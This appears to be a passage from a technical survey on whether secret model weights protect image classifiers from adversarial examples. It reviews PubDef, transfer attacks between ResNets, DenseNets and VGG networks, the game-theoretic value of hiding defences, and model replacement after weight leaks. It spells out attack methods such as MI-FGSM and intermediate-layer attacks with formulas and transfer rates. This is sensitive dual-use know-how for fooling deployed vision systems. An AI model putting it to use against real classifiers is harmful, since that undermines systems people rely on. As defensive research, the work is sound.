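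Suppose the chosen class leads by κ logits on the surrogate and by κ − d on the target, where d is the difference between the two networks' leads for that image. The example keeps its wrong label on the target whenever κ is greater than d. At κ = 0, any positive d makes the example fail, whereas at κ = 20, d would have to reach 20 logits.

This probably explains most of the difference between the 98% here and Katzir and Elovici's 8% on MNIST. They trained their networks on the same images, which should have helped the attacker, but their adversarial examples lay just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

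Reaching 98% took larger distortions, which were possible because the C&W attack doesn't cap distortion. Carlini and Wagner judge that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distortion of about 3.8, so the changes are often visible in examples averaging 5.1. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples needed roughly four times the usual distortion, but the changes were still too small to see. The baseline also involved only one architecture, so it doesn't test how well the method works from a ResNet to a DenseNet.

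### What a white-box test cannot measure

Supporters of secrecy can accept these results and reply that tests with disclosed weights measure the worst case. Let A_w be a network's accuracy after the best attack that uses its weights, and A_s its accuracy after the best attack that does not. Then

A_w ≤ A_s

because having the weights never makes an attacker weaker. A high A_w guarantees that A_s is high as well. But for an ordinary network A_w is close to zero, and A_s could be anywhere above it. Secrecy is worth the difference, A_s − A_w, and no test that discloses the weights can measure that by itself.

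The critics' own experiments suggest that attacks can be substantially harder without the weights. Thermometer encoding kept 67% accuracy against transferred examples and 30% against the repaired white-box attack, though a better transfer attack might have narrowed the gap. Of the ten defences Carlini and Wagner tested, the most effective was a detection method that switches off parts of the network at random. It made attacks with the weights nearly as hard as attacks without them, so by that measure, withholding the weights hindered the attacker about as much as the best defence did.

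The rules of evaluation also allow secret weights. Athalye and colleagues include weights among the things a defender might hold back, as long as the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. Carlini and colleagues accept that testing a spam filter against outside attackers should look very different from worst-case testing of a self-driving car's vision.

A defence that relies only on secrecy can fail all at once. Shan and colleagues consider attacks made without the weights weaker and think existing protection against them is reasonable, but they expect a determined attacker to breach a valuable server eventually. Once the attacker has the weights, an ordinary network has almost no protection until its owner replaces it, whereas one that had passed a sound white-box test would be about as hard to fool as before.

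## The view that secrecy helps only alongside other defences

Keeping weights secret stops white-box attacks but not transfer or query attacks, so some researchers treat secrecy as one of several defences, each meant to stop an attack that the others don't.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) built a training method around this idea. They rely on secrecy to prevent white-box attacks. Query attacks need many attempts, so the owner can hinder them by limiting queries, monitoring them or adding random noise. Neither secrecy nor these query defences stop someone who downloads a public network, computes an adversarial example on it and submits the result once, so the model itself has to withstand that attack. In slides for a talk, Sitawarin and colleagues drew the three protections as slices of Swiss cheese, each blocking an attack that would pass through the holes in the others.

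The more common approach is to make a model withstand attackers who have its weights. The usual method, adversarial training, greatly reduces accuracy. In the PubDef experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 63.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.4% for an undefended model. A model that only has to resist attacks that get past the other protections should lose less accuracy.

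### PubDef's assumed attacker

The attacker in PubDef's threat model has full access to the weights of any public model trained for the same task and can use any known attack algorithm. They can submit one or more altered images to the target but can't run a query attack. They don't know the target's weights or training data, and they can't train or fine-tune their own network. The defender knows the same public models.

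The ban on training is the most debatable of these assumptions. Sitawarin and colleagues justify it by saying that suitable data may not be public, or that training may cost more than the attack is worth. That is plausible for a malware detector built on a company's private files, but much less so for a classifier of everyday objects, since anyone can download labelled photographs.

These assumptions limit the attacker to s·a ways of making an adversarial example, where s is the number of public models and a is the number of attack algorithms. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is the model's accuracy after the attack.

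In the simplest version of the game, the defender trains a separate network against each of the attacker's options and picks one at random, using the best possible probabilities. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated the result for four attacks, each using the PGD algorithm on a different public model. When both sides played optimally, accuracy averaged 73.0%. Each network was accurate against the attack it had been trained on, but the defender often picked a network trained on a different attack from the one used. A single network trained on all four attacks was at least 90.4% accurate against each.

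PubDef trains a single network of this kind. It minimises the average over the training images of

L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ′), y)

Here f is the network being trained, x is a clean image and y is its label. The altered image xᵢ′ comes from the i-th combination of public model and attack, and πᵢ is that combination's weight. The weights can be equal or higher for the combinations that currently cause the highest loss. Picking one combination at random at each step works about as well in most cases.

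The formula resembles ordinary adversarial training, in which the attack targets f itself and the trainer has to recompute the altered images as f changes. PubDef's altered images come from other networks, so the owner can compute them once, before training starts. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as long with PubDef as with adversarial training.

### Which public models to train against

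Training against every public model would be slow and turned out to be mostly unnecessary. The models' training method mattered most. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the models by method into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the total change, and training to resist image corruption. PubDef uses one surrogate from each group. For CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and for ImageNet, it uses only three surrogates, because public models trained with a limit on the total change were hard to find.

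Leaving out a group could sharply reduce accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst transfer attack was 88.6% with all four groups, 83.4% without the ordinary model and 56.9% without the corruption-resistant one. Using 8, 12 or all 24 surrogates instead of four raised this accuracy by only about one point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried making a network unlike the public ones by penalising it during training when its gradients aligned with theirs. This network kept 49.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst transfer attack, compared with 88.6% for PubDef. Low gradient alignment with known surrogates therefore gives some protection, but training on the attacks themselves, as PubDef does, works much better.

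### How well PubDef worked

For each of the three image collections, the researchers gathered 24 models, most of them public. Half had ordinary training and half had some form of robust training. Pairing each model with each of 11 attack algorithms gave 264 combinations, and they reported accuracy under the most damaging one. This measure is demanding because a real attacker might not know which combination to choose.

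| Images | Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
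| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef trained only on PGD examples from three or four surrogates, so its training included almost none of the 264 attacks. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks it had trained on and 63.0% against the strongest attack overall. Attacks computed on several surrogates at once were no more effective than those from the best single surrogate.

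Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space of possible changes. For three CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 values, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates. This explanation does not fit perturbations from ordinary surrogates well, because they had much less in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04.

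The figures for the other models need more caution. An accuracy of exactly 0.0% is typical of a white-box attack, and the paper does not identify the undefended networks it tested. Its threat model does not allow the target to be used as a surrogate, but one of the ImageNet surrogates is a public ResNet-50. If the undefended model was the same network, the 0.0% is not evidence about transfer.

The same question applies to the adversarially trained models. The ImageNet model is a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020, and a ResNet-50 from the same work is on the list of surrogates. The CIFAR-100 model also seems to be on the surrogate list for its dataset. The CIFAR-10 model is not on its list, and it lost only 16.5 points to the worst attack, while the other two lost 36.0 and 26.8.

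PubDef's advantage over adversarial training does not depend on the answer. Even under the transfer attack that hurt it most, PubDef classified as large a share of ImageNet pictures correctly as the adversarially trained model did with no attack. The doubt about the undefended models matters more here, because their 0.0% accuracy makes secrecy alone look worthless.

### What PubDef leaves to the other protections

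PubDef gives no protection once the weights leak. A PGD attack that used the weights reduced its accuracy to 0%. PubDef trains the network to resist the perturbations that public models produce, but an attacker who has the network's gradients can find others.

It is also weak against queries. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack, which uses the target's scores, cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. The adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. The researchers then added an existing defence against query attacks, which uses random noise:

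| Model | Clean images, no noise | After 1,000 queries, no noise | Clean images, with noise | After 1,000 queries, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

The combination worked better than either part alone, as the Swiss cheese picture implies. But adding the noise cut PubDef's lead over adversarial training on clean images from 10.8 points to 3.9. An attacker could also cancel out some of the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers, though this would take more queries.

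Sitawarin and colleagues list further limits of PubDef. It is unsuitable for a model that runs on users' devices, since users can extract the weights. A determined attacker could collect training images, perhaps have the target model label them, and train a private surrogate. The defence also covers only attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The surrogates in the test did not include a network trained with PubDef, though the code is public and an attacker who could afford the training might well start with such a network.

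### Matching the surrogate to the target

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found that using a surrogate with the same kind of training as the target can make a large difference to transfer attacks. They divide the problem much as Sitawarin and colleagues do. In their view, secret weights prevent white-box attacks and query limits counter most query attacks, so transfer is the most realistic remaining threat. They asked whether the owner should also hide that a model has been trained to resist attacks.

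They assembled 181 working models, 92 undefended and 89 defended. They set 18 aside as surrogates and used the rest as targets. On each surrogate they ran nine attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues report these average increases in the share of images that the targets misclassified, in percentage points:

| Images | Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
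|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 19.3 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 7.1 | 4.0 |

Attackers did better when they matched the defender's choice of whether to use robust training. This is probably because an attack on an undefended surrogate exploits the easiest weaknesses it finds, which are the ones robust training removes. A defended surrogate lacks those weaknesses too, so an attack on it has to find input changes that fool a robustly trained model.

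Adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between networks with the same architecture when only one of them is robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. PGD examples computed on the ordinary network fooled it every time but fooled the robust network only 0.4% of the time. Examples computed on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

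One of the nine attacks, LGV, was an exception. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which may undo the surrogate's defence. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets still misclassified more than 90% of the LGV examples made with the two most robust of the three defended surrogates.

The attacker doesn't need to know how strong the target's defence is. In a further test, Fenaux and colleagues used ten defended surrogates, ranging from weak to strong, to attack defended CIFAR-10 models. They found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred.

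Earlier tests had mostly used undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error of defended targets, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the ratio was 2.15. PubDef's test largely avoids this flaw, because half its surrogates had robust training.

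These results also bear on the doubt about PubDef's baselines. The 17.19 points are close to the 16.5 that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model lost in that test. On ImageNet, the strongest attack added only about 8 points to the average defended model's error, while the ImageNet baseline lost 26.8. The comparison is inexact because average losses are smaller than worst-case losses and the PubDef paper does not state its perturbation budget. Still, this mismatch would be expected if the ImageNet baseline had faced attacks computed with its own weights. If transfer attacks really lower such a model's accuracy by about 8 points, PubDef's lead on attacked images is nearer 8 points than 27.

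### What it is worth to hide the defence

Fenaux and colleagues used their measurements to compare two games. In the Nash game, the attacker and the defender each choose a defended or an undefended model without seeing the other's choice. In the Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The weights stay secret in both games, so the difference in the defender's results is the value of hiding whether its model is defended.

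The ImageNet payoffs for one attack, VNI-FGSM, illustrate this. Each payoff is the share of attacked images that the target model misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified without the attack.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender reveals the choice, the attacker matches it. The error is 58.16% for an undefended target and 36.41% for a defended one, so the defender chooses the defended model.

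If the choice is hidden, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Let q be the probability of that. The attacker's expected result is

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) with an undefended surrogate

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) with a defended surrogate

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher figure, so the defender's best choice is the q that makes the two figures equal. That q is about 0.215, and it makes both figures 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate about 5% of the time.

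Hiding the defence reduces the error by 0.34 points. The defence itself reduces it by 21.75 points, about 64 times as much, even when the attacker is fully informed. Hiding the defence helps little because the attacker can use a defended surrogate nearly every time and lose little when the guess is wrong.

Hiding the choice did not help against the same attack on CIFAR-10, because a defended target did better whichever surrogate the attacker used. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, this secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not help on CIFAR-10.

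Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. Their figures support this only weakly, because replacing the defended surrogate in the table with the most robust one they had would change 36.41% to 36.05%, a bigger difference than the 0.34 points in question. They suggest that concealment would help a defender more if they could choose among several quite different defences, but they did not test this.

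### Replacing a model after a leak

A leak of the weights defeats both secrecy and PubDef, so the owner needs a replacement model that is no easier to attack with the leaked weights. Shan and colleagues trained each version on different extra images and added a filter to detect attacks computed on leaked versions. Ding and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later found that attacks still transferred at rates of around 90% and that the filter became less effective with each leak.

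Their own method chooses the extra data deliberately. It starts with a network trained only on the original images, whose inner layers turn each image into a list of features. The method takes a point at the edge of the feature-space region for the class the owner wants to protect, and moves it further out. It then alters computer-generated images until their features lie close to that point, labels them as that class, and trains a new network on the original and extra images together. The extra images bend the decision boundary in a direction specific to that version of the network.

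Ding and colleagues prove that this can work for a simple two-class model whose boundary is a straight line. They define the attackable region AR of a version as all the points that really belong to the other class but that the version assigns to the protected one. Transfer from version 1 to version 2 is

area(AR₁ ∩ AR₂) / area(AR₁)

If the owner places the extra points well, the two regions do not overlap and nothing transfers. Randomly chosen points fall on the same side about half the time, and in those cases the regions overlap heavily. With more than two versions, some overlap is hard to avoid, and the limit that Ding and colleagues can guarantee rises with each version.

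For real networks, they trained a pool of 50 candidates and chose versions from it one at a time. At each step, they attacked every remaining candidate using all the versions already chosen and took the one that resisted best. They tested sequences of eight versions with targeted PGD attacks:

| Images | Architecture | Clean accuracy, original model | Clean accuracy, new versions | Average transfer between two versions |
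|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet-121 | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

The versions in each row share an architecture and the original training images, so the right differences in weights can block most transfer on their own. The count includes only attacks that had already succeeded on the leaked version.

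Unlike new cryptographic keys, new versions of a model give less protection as more of the earlier versions leak. An attacker who had the first seven CIFAR-10 versions and computed adversarial examples on all of them together fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding Shan and colleagues' filter reduced this to 22.5%.

An attacker with the original training images could also train their own versions of the model. Ding and colleagues reply that there are too many possible replacements to enumerate. They found that attacks built from one leaked CIFAR-10 model had transfer rates below 20% on 25 of the other 49 models in the pool. However, an attacker might do better with a set of surrogates trained for the purpose than with a single leaked model.

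The method also depends on the owner noticing the leak. Ding and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet because it requires training many networks. They call for tests with stronger combined attacks than the ones they used.

### Secret keys and separate copies

The block-wise defence uses a secret key to scramble images in the same way during training and classification. A surrogate trained without the key is trained on differently arranged images, so its gradients should be of little use to an attacker. In the designers' tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the defended network kept nearly all its accuracy against PGD attackers who lacked the key.

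They later reported that the defence was weak against attacks that don't use gradients, and proposed a vote among several models with different keys. Query attacks can succeed without knowledge of the key because the deployed system applies it to every image it receives. A system with a secret key therefore still needs limits on queries.

Keys can also make copies of a model differ. This matters for a product such as a camera that contains a complete network, because if all the copies are identical, someone who buys one has the weights of all of them. *Sitatapatra* gives each copy its own key and also tries to trace a detected adversarial example to the copy used to make it, which might deter customers who can be identified.

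Customers who pool their copies would be in much the same position as an attacker with several leaked versions. Ding and colleagues' results suggest this could be a serious problem, although their versions don't vary in the same way as *Sitatapatra*'s copies. Separate copies also don't protect a device from its own holder, who has that copy's weights and can test attacks on it privately.

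## How often plain gradient attacks transfer between convolutional networks

How well secret weights protect a model depends partly on how often a simple attack, computed on a public network, also fools a hidden network of a different design. Published rates range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers ran their tests, especially how much they let the attacker change each image. When the changes are faint and the target has no special defence, most rates are between about 5% and 65%.

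### From a ResNet to a DenseNet

Huang and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10: a ResNet-18, a DenseNet-121, a GoogLeNet and an SENet-18, which resembles a ResNet but also learns to strengthen or weaken each channel. Each network classified about 95% of the unaltered test images correctly. The researchers then computed several attacks on one network and measured the accuracy of all four. No pixel value could change by more than 0.015, which is about 4/255 if the values run from 0 to 1. With the ResNet-18 as the surrogate, these were the accuracies after attack:

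| Attack | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 7.3% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| DeepFool | 48.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| FGSM | 47.7% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| I-FGSM | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 5.7% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 45.1% |

DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, so its examples, like those of the basic C&W attack, barely cross it. The other three attacks raise the loss as far as the budget allows. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum, which means that it keeps a running total of the gradients from earlier steps:

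gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Each pixel then moves in the direction given by the sign of gₜ₊₁. The constant μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and dividing each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all steps on the same scale. A direction that recurs over several steps therefore affects the total more than one that appears only once.

The choice of attack mattered far more here than the choice of target. C&W lowered the DenseNet's accuracy from 95.6% to 84.4%, making it misclassify about 12% of the images it had classified correctly. MI-FGSM made it misclassify 63% of them.

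The C&W figures also seem to rest on much less data than the others, probably 96 images instead of the full test set of 10,000. Every C&W figure in the paper matches a whole number of images out of 96, and the MI-FGSM figures do not. If so, the 84.4% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the gap between the DenseNet and the SENet is a single image. C&W would still transfer much worse than MI-FGSM. The researchers also used a version of C&W that aims at a random wrong label, because it performed better, but they counted any error as a success.

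FGSM transferred worse than I-FGSM in this test, although Kurakin and colleagues had found the opposite. This may be partly because the perturbation budget was small. A single step of this size left the surrogate with 47.7% accuracy, so many of the examples failed even on the network used to generate them.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on all 50,000 ImageNet test images, with a ResNet-18, a DenseNet-121, a SqueezeNet and an AlexNet, but published the results as curves, without exact percentages. The closest available number is the 35.5% transfer rate that Levy and colleagues measured for PGD from a ResNet-18 to a DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-10, Levy and colleagues measured a rate of 20.4% with a budget of 1/255. Huang and colleagues' I-FGSM, with about four times that budget, made the DenseNet misclassify 52% of the images it had classified correctly.

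### Disturbing an inner layer

Huang and colleagues suspected that ordinary attacks overfit to the surrogate by exploiting details that other networks do not share. Their remedy, the intermediate level attack, runs an ordinary attack first and uses the result only as a guide.

Let F_l(x) be the output of layer l of the surrogate for the image x. Ten steps of an ordinary attack produce an altered image x′, which changes the layer's output by

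Δ′ = F_l(x′) − F_l(x)

The method then goes back to the clean image and spends another ten steps looking for a different altered image, x″, within the same pixel budget. It maximises the dot product

Δ″ · Δ′, where Δ″ = F_l(x″) − F_l(x)

The dot product grows when Δ″ gets larger or its direction gets closer to that of Δ′. The method can therefore increase the dot product by making the disturbance larger, even if its direction shifts slightly. This works in an inner layer because nothing directly limits how far the layer's output can move, whereas the budget limits the size of the change to the image itself.

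With the ResNet-18 as surrogate, this lowered the DenseNet's accuracy from 84.4% to 41.7% when the guide was a C&W example, from 35.1% to 30.4% when it was an MI-FGSM example, and from 45.8% to 27.7%, the lowest of the three, when it was an I-FGSM example. The ordinary attacks ran for as many steps in total, so extra computation does not explain the gain. The I-FGSM version became weaker on the surrogate, whose accuracy rose from 3.3% to 7.6%, as one would expect if the original attack had been overfitting to it.

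The attacker has to choose which layer to attack, and can do so without access to the target. Huang and colleagues attacked each layer in turn and plotted the factor by which the disturbance grew, ‖Δ″‖ / ‖Δ′‖, throughout the surrogate. The last layer that still showed a peak was usually the best choice or close to it. In the ResNet-18, it was the third of the four main groups of layers.

They explain this with what they call the best transfer direction, the change that would fool as many different networks as possible. They estimated it with a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks. The guide from I-FGSM was closer to this direction in later layers than in earlier ones, which favours a late layer. Using the four-network perturbation itself as the guide improved attacks on early layers a great deal and attacks on late layers only a little. The very last layers worked less well,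 probably because the surrogate's decision boundary is almost flat there, while the boundaries networks share are not.

A second version of the method adds a setting to balance the size of the disturbance against its direction. It lowered the DenseNet's accuracy by only about one more percentage point and needed separate tuning for each model. The ImageNet tests started from two attacks already designed to transfer, computed on an Inception v3 with a budget of about 15/255. The method lowered an Inception v4's accuracy under one attack from 21.5% to 16.3%, and under the other from 50.2% to 26.7%.

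The C&W result matters most for the dispute over secrecy. The attacker more than halved the number of images the DenseNet still classified correctly without learning anything new about it, so the original 84.4% was a poor measure of how well the hidden weights protected the model.

### How much the image changes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, reported some of the first transfer tables for large ImageNet networks. They tested three ResNets, a VGG-16 and a GoogLeNet on 100 images that all five classified correctly. Their main attack used an optimiser to lower the probability of the true label, and they measured distortion as the root mean square deviation:

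RMSD = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ* − xᵢ)² / N )

Here x is the original image, x* is the altered image, and N is the number of pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 8 gives an RMSD of 8.

When the optimiser took small steps, the average RMSD was about 1.3. The attack fooled its own surrogate every time, but the other networks classified between 84% and 100% of the images correctly, with an average of 92%. The researchers then increased only the step size, which raised the RMSD to about 23 and lowered the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%, with an average of 20%. The average transfer rate therefore rose from 8% to 80%.

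An RMSD of 23 is a large distortion, since an attack with the usual budget of 16/255 cannot exceed an RMSD of 16. Some of the errors at 23 are probably not due to the gradients. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of the same strength, accuracy dropped to between 67% (for GoogLeNet) and 86%. Random noise at an RMSD of 5 caused almost no errors.

However, more distortion doesn't always help with a particular image. The researchers moved one picture further and further along VGG-16's gradient and recorded how a ResNet-152 classified it. The ResNet misclassified the picture early on, then classified it correctly again, and kept switching, so the distortions that fooled it formed four separate intervals. An attacker who goes slightly further to be safe can therefore end up with an image that fails.

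Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tried to set fairer distortion budgets for comparing attacks. They noted that attacks can first succeed at distortions that differ by several orders of magnitude, so any fixed threshold favours some attacks. They ran each attack until it had changed the image strongly, then trimmed the change at each pixel to a chosen limit. They also rounded every pixel value to a whole number, because ordinary image files store whole numbers and rounding can undo a very small perturbation.

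They used five networks, two from the VGG family and three related to Inception. For the best surrogate under each attack, these were the average success rates:

| Limit per pixel | FGSM | I-FGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20/255 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30/255 | 71% | 81% | 71% |
| 50/255 | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| 70/255 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

C&W did about as well as FGSM here, whereas it did much worse than FGSM on CIFAR-10. Petrov and Hospedales ran C&W with a high confidence setting and a high learning rate, so its weakness in other transfer tests is probably mostly due to the settings used there.

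These averages overstate transfer because they include the surrogate, VGG-19. If the attack always fooled VGG-19 and the average weights the five networks equally, the 48% for C&W at 10/255 implies only 35% for the other four, which include VGG-19's close relative VGG-16. But the test used only images that all five networks had classified correctly with at least 98% confidence, which makes it harder for the attacker.

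Even a fair limit on the change per pixel is a crude guide to what people can see, because changing one pixel by 100 counts the same as changing all of them by 100. Petrov and Hospedales therefore also compared the attacks using structural similarity, which matches human perception more closely. The overall pattern stayed the same, because their attacks all spread changes over the whole image.

### Errors the attacker can choose

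Transfer falls sharply when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Liu and colleagues hand-picked a target label for each of their 100 images, far in meaning from the true one. At an RMSD of about 23, every targeted example produced the chosen label on its surrogate, but other networks gave that label only 0% to 4% of the time, or about 1.6% on average. The untargeted attack fooled those networks 80% of the time at the same distortion.

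With a larger change, at an RMSD of about 31, the rate on other networks was still between 0% and 5%. The highest rate rose only to 10% when an attack counted as a success if the chosen label was among the network's five most likely answers.

The networks' mistakes were still related. When untargeted examples made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although 999 wrong labels were possible. A wrong label that an untargeted attack happens to produce can thus carry over to another network, but one that the attacker chooses rarely does. Keeping weights secret therefore protects better against an attacker who needs a specific answer, such as another person's identity, than against one who only wants a filter to miss a forbidden picture.

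Attacks on several surrogates at once narrow the gap considerably, but they belong with the methods designed for transfer.

### Which networks make good surrogates

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models from seven families, testing 306 surrogate-target pairs, in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. Adversarial examples from the two VGG networks transferred well to all the other models, while most examples from other networks transferred well only within their own family. With untargeted I-FGSM, the transfer rate within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families was close to 100% between networks of different depths, but it could be much lower between families.

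The budget in that test was 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in the paper's description of the C&W attack, this is about 76/255, nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255, and the changes are easy to see. Even with changes this large, differences in architecture blocked many of the examples, but the near-perfect transfer within families is weak evidence of how well subtle attacks transfer.

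Liu and colleagues' results suggest a weaker family effect. At an RMSD of about 23, examples made on one ResNet reduced the average accuracy of other ResNets to 19% and that of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet to 17%, so being related made no visible difference. At the much smaller distortion, average accuracy was about 88% for other ResNets and 95% for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which means the examples fooled other ResNets more than twice as often. With only 100 images, a single figure in these tables can easily be off by 8 points, but the difference at small distortions appears in most of the pairs.

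Transfer can also depend on direction. Su and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception v2, while those made on Inception v2 did not transfer very well to VGG. They suggest that later designs build on VGG's plain convolutional layers. If so, an attack on VGG would exploit something most networks have, while an attack on a newer network might depend on that network's special features. Petrov and Hospedales also found that VGG networks were the strongest surrogates for all three of their attacks.

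This gives an attacker who knows nothing about the target a sensible starting point. Su and colleagues point out that an attacker could also use the family pattern to infer a hidden model's architecture, by submitting examples made for each family and seeing which work best. Hiding the architecture along with the weights may therefore add little protection against an attacker who can see the model's answers.

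They ranked FGSM first for untargeted transfer, then I-FGSM, then a relative of C&W that also limits the sum of the absolute changes, and then C&W. Attacks with fewer iterations generally transferred better. This agrees with Kurakin and colleagues' results but not with Huang and colleagues' or with Petrov and Hospedales' table, in which I-FGSM did better than FGSM at most of the limits tested. Neither FGSM nor I-FGSM seems to transfer better across all budgets and settings.

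*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* tested five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, at a perturbation budget of 38/255. The best surrogate for attacking AlexNet was ViT-L, the larger transformer, even though their designs appear the least alike of any pair in the test. Examples made on ViT-L fooled AlexNet 34.2% of the time with PGD, 12.5% with C&W and 94.2% with MI-FGSM. A large difference in design therefore does not guarantee low transfer, at least with perturbations of this size.

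### Preprocessing

Before an image reaches a network, software resizes it and converts its pixel values to the scale used in training. Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial examples could greatly reduce transfer. Their networks accepted images of different sizes, so they cropped the altered images or added a white border instead of resizing them. If an attacker doesn't know how a hidden system prepares its images, some adversarial examples may fail to transfer even with a good surrogate.

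A mistake in numerical scale can also make an attack look much more transferable than it is. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) tested an Inception v3, a VGG-19 and a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The VGG and the ResNet use values on a scale 255 units wide, shifted by the average colour of the training images, while Inception v3 uses values from −1 to 1. A budget of ε = 8 is small on the 255-unit scale but four times the full width of Inception v3's scale.

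An ε of 8 is four times the full input range of Inception v3, so PGD with that budget replaced the pictures with noise. The resulting images transferred to VGG-19 and ResNet-50 100% of the time, because no network could have recognised them. With the budget corrected to 8/127.5, which equals 8/255 of the full range, the rates were 19% for VGG-19 and 14% for ResNet-50. A version of C&W that limits the largest change transferred in 97% to 100% of cases, but most of its images were nearly blank.

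Basic C&W, which made only small changes, gave the lowest rates:

| Surrogate | Inception v3 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | – | 17% | 12% |
| VGG-19 | 6% | – | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 9% | 17% | – |

These figures include only examples that fooled the surrogate. VGG-19 was the weakest surrogate here, so its advantage in other studies does not hold for every attack.

Lindqvist also reports PGD rates of 31% to 42% from VGG-19 and ResNet-50, but these are doubtful. In the attacked images, every positive pixel value had moved down and every negative one up, towards the range from 0 to 1. Lindqvist treats this as a property of the attacks and uses it to detect them. But PGD follows the sign of the gradient, and nothing makes the gradient point towards that range at every pixel. The software probably clipped the converted values to a range meant for ordinary images. If so,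 the gradients had little influence on the result, and the attack mostly reduced the contrast.

More than one paper contains errors of scale. Huang and colleagues note that earlier versions of their work contained ImageNet results with incorrect normalisation. For one CIFAR-10 comparison, two versions of their paper report identical accuracies but different budgets, 0.015 in one and 0.03 in the other. Both could be right if 0.015 is on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.03 is on a scale from −1 to 1, but a reader who assumed that 0.03 was also on the 0 to 1 scale would think the attacker's budget was twice as large as it was.

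### Easy images and similar labels

Katzir and Elovici's experiment on handwritten digits showed that transfer depends heavily on the starting image. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* found the same for photographs. The researchers kept the 19,025 ImageNet pictures that all seven of their networks classified correctly, and attacked each of them on every network. They then sorted the pictures by the ratio

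Q = probability of the runner-up class / probability of the top class

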